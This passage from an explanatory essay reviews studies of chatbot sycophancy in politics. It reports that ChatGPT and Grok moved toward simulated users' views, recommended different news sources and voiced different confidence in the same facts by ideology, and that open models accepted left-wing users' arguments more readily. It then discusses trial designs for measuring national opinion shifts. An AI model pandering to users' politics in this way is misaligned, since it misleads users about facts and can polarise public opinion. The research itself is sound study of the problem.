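Two newer studies directly measure how chatbots respond to people with different politics. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. In early 2026, the characters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the character's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This makes Burn-Murdoch's finding on conspiracy theories less reassuring, because a chatbot can avoid endorsing a false claim and still sound less sure that it is false.

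Unlike typical users, however, the characters were instructed to convince the chatbot and to end the conversation once they had succeeded or given up. Most people who raise politics with a chatbot want information or help with a text, as Zu found, so they put much less pressure on it.

The study suggests that the formula's s is often above zero, which weakens a chatbot's pull on its users, but it doesn't show that s exceeds 1. Agreement might still polarise people by making them more certain of what they already think, an effect the formula leaves out. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long trial, cites experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their confidence.

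In the theoretical model of *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), AI advice is least distorted when a person's political preferences and factual beliefs point the same way. The distortion matters most when they conflict, as they do for a voter who wants lower taxes but suspects that a tax cut would hurt the economy. If this is right, people with mixed views are most at risk, contrary to the assumption that agreement does the most damage. The model's predictions still need testing on real users.

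Sycophancy can also move the national average if chatbots agree more readily with one side. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) replayed 5,376 debates from Debate.org to Qwen and Llama models. By the end, the models accepted the arguments of 39.0 percent of left-wing users, 15.5 percent of right-wing users and 3.3 percent of radical-right users.

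The left-wing users might have been defending positions that the models already held, so the researchers also ran debates in which simulated users with different politics argued for the same position. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. But the users argued differently, so the models may have been responding to the reasoning as much as to the person. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax as a burden on workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach.

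In an invented example, half of a chatbot's users are at −1 and half at +1, and its default position is −0.4. If it moves halfway toward each user's position, the formula gives an average shift of 0.04 to the left. If it moves 80 percent of the way toward left-wing users but only 20 percent toward right-wing ones, the average shift is 0.10 to the left. The shift is larger with the same default position because right-wing users now hear much more disagreement.

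Whether chatbots accommodate the left or the right more may depend on the model and the test. Törnberg and Schimmel found that answers from commercial models, including GPT-5, moved much further toward conservatives than toward progressives. Elbouanani and colleagues tested only open models. One of these, a small Qwen model, favoured left-wing users, but that preference disappeared after they fine-tuned it on articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. When they fine-tuned the same model on Wikipedia's versions of those articles, it favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points.

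### What it would take to detect a national shift

Opinion polls alone can't show whether chatbots have moved a country's opinion. Two polls would need about 39,000 respondents each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point change in support for a policy, and about 2.7 million each to have the same chance of detecting the shift of 0.0024 in the invented case. Wars, recessions and election campaigns also move opinion by much more than 0.0024.

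Studying the users is much easier. In the same example, the lasting shift among people who discuss politics with the chatbot is 0.024, ten times the national figure. A randomised trial would need about 27,000 people per group to detect it, or perhaps 6,000 if it gained as much precision from participants' earlier answers as Velez and colleagues seem to have. Researchers could then multiply the result by the share of adults who discuss politics with the chatbot to estimate the national shift.

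The proposed trial would follow 600 to 900 people for six months. One group would have free use of a chatbot, another would use the same chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives, and a third would have no access to it. This is the right kind of comparison, but with at most 300 people per group it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or more. That is three times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. According to the proposal, some people won't use the chatbot they are given, and some in the control group will use another one. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

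Conversation logs can supply the figures for exposure. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that they capture natural behaviour better than laboratory experiments do but aren't designed to show cause and effect. For example, Zu's study found that American users began taking sides more often and expressing more extreme views in their conversations when news organisations called the 2024 presidential election, while users elsewhere did not. The election had changed what people said to chatbots, but someone who looked only at the American logs might have concluded that chatbots had changed people's politics.

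Sudden changes to a product could help separate the two. If a company introduced a new default model in some countries a few months earlier than in others, researchers could compare how opinion changed in the two groups. Many countries would have to take part, because a single country's politics can shift for its own reasons. Companies could also assign versions to users at random and invite them to take surveys, which would give a trial enough participants.

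A trial that randomises individuals would still miss chatbots' indirect influence. People repeat what a chatbot told them to friends who don't use it, and journalists and politicians use chatbots too. To measure this influence, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or regions and survey everyone there, including people who have never used a chatbot.
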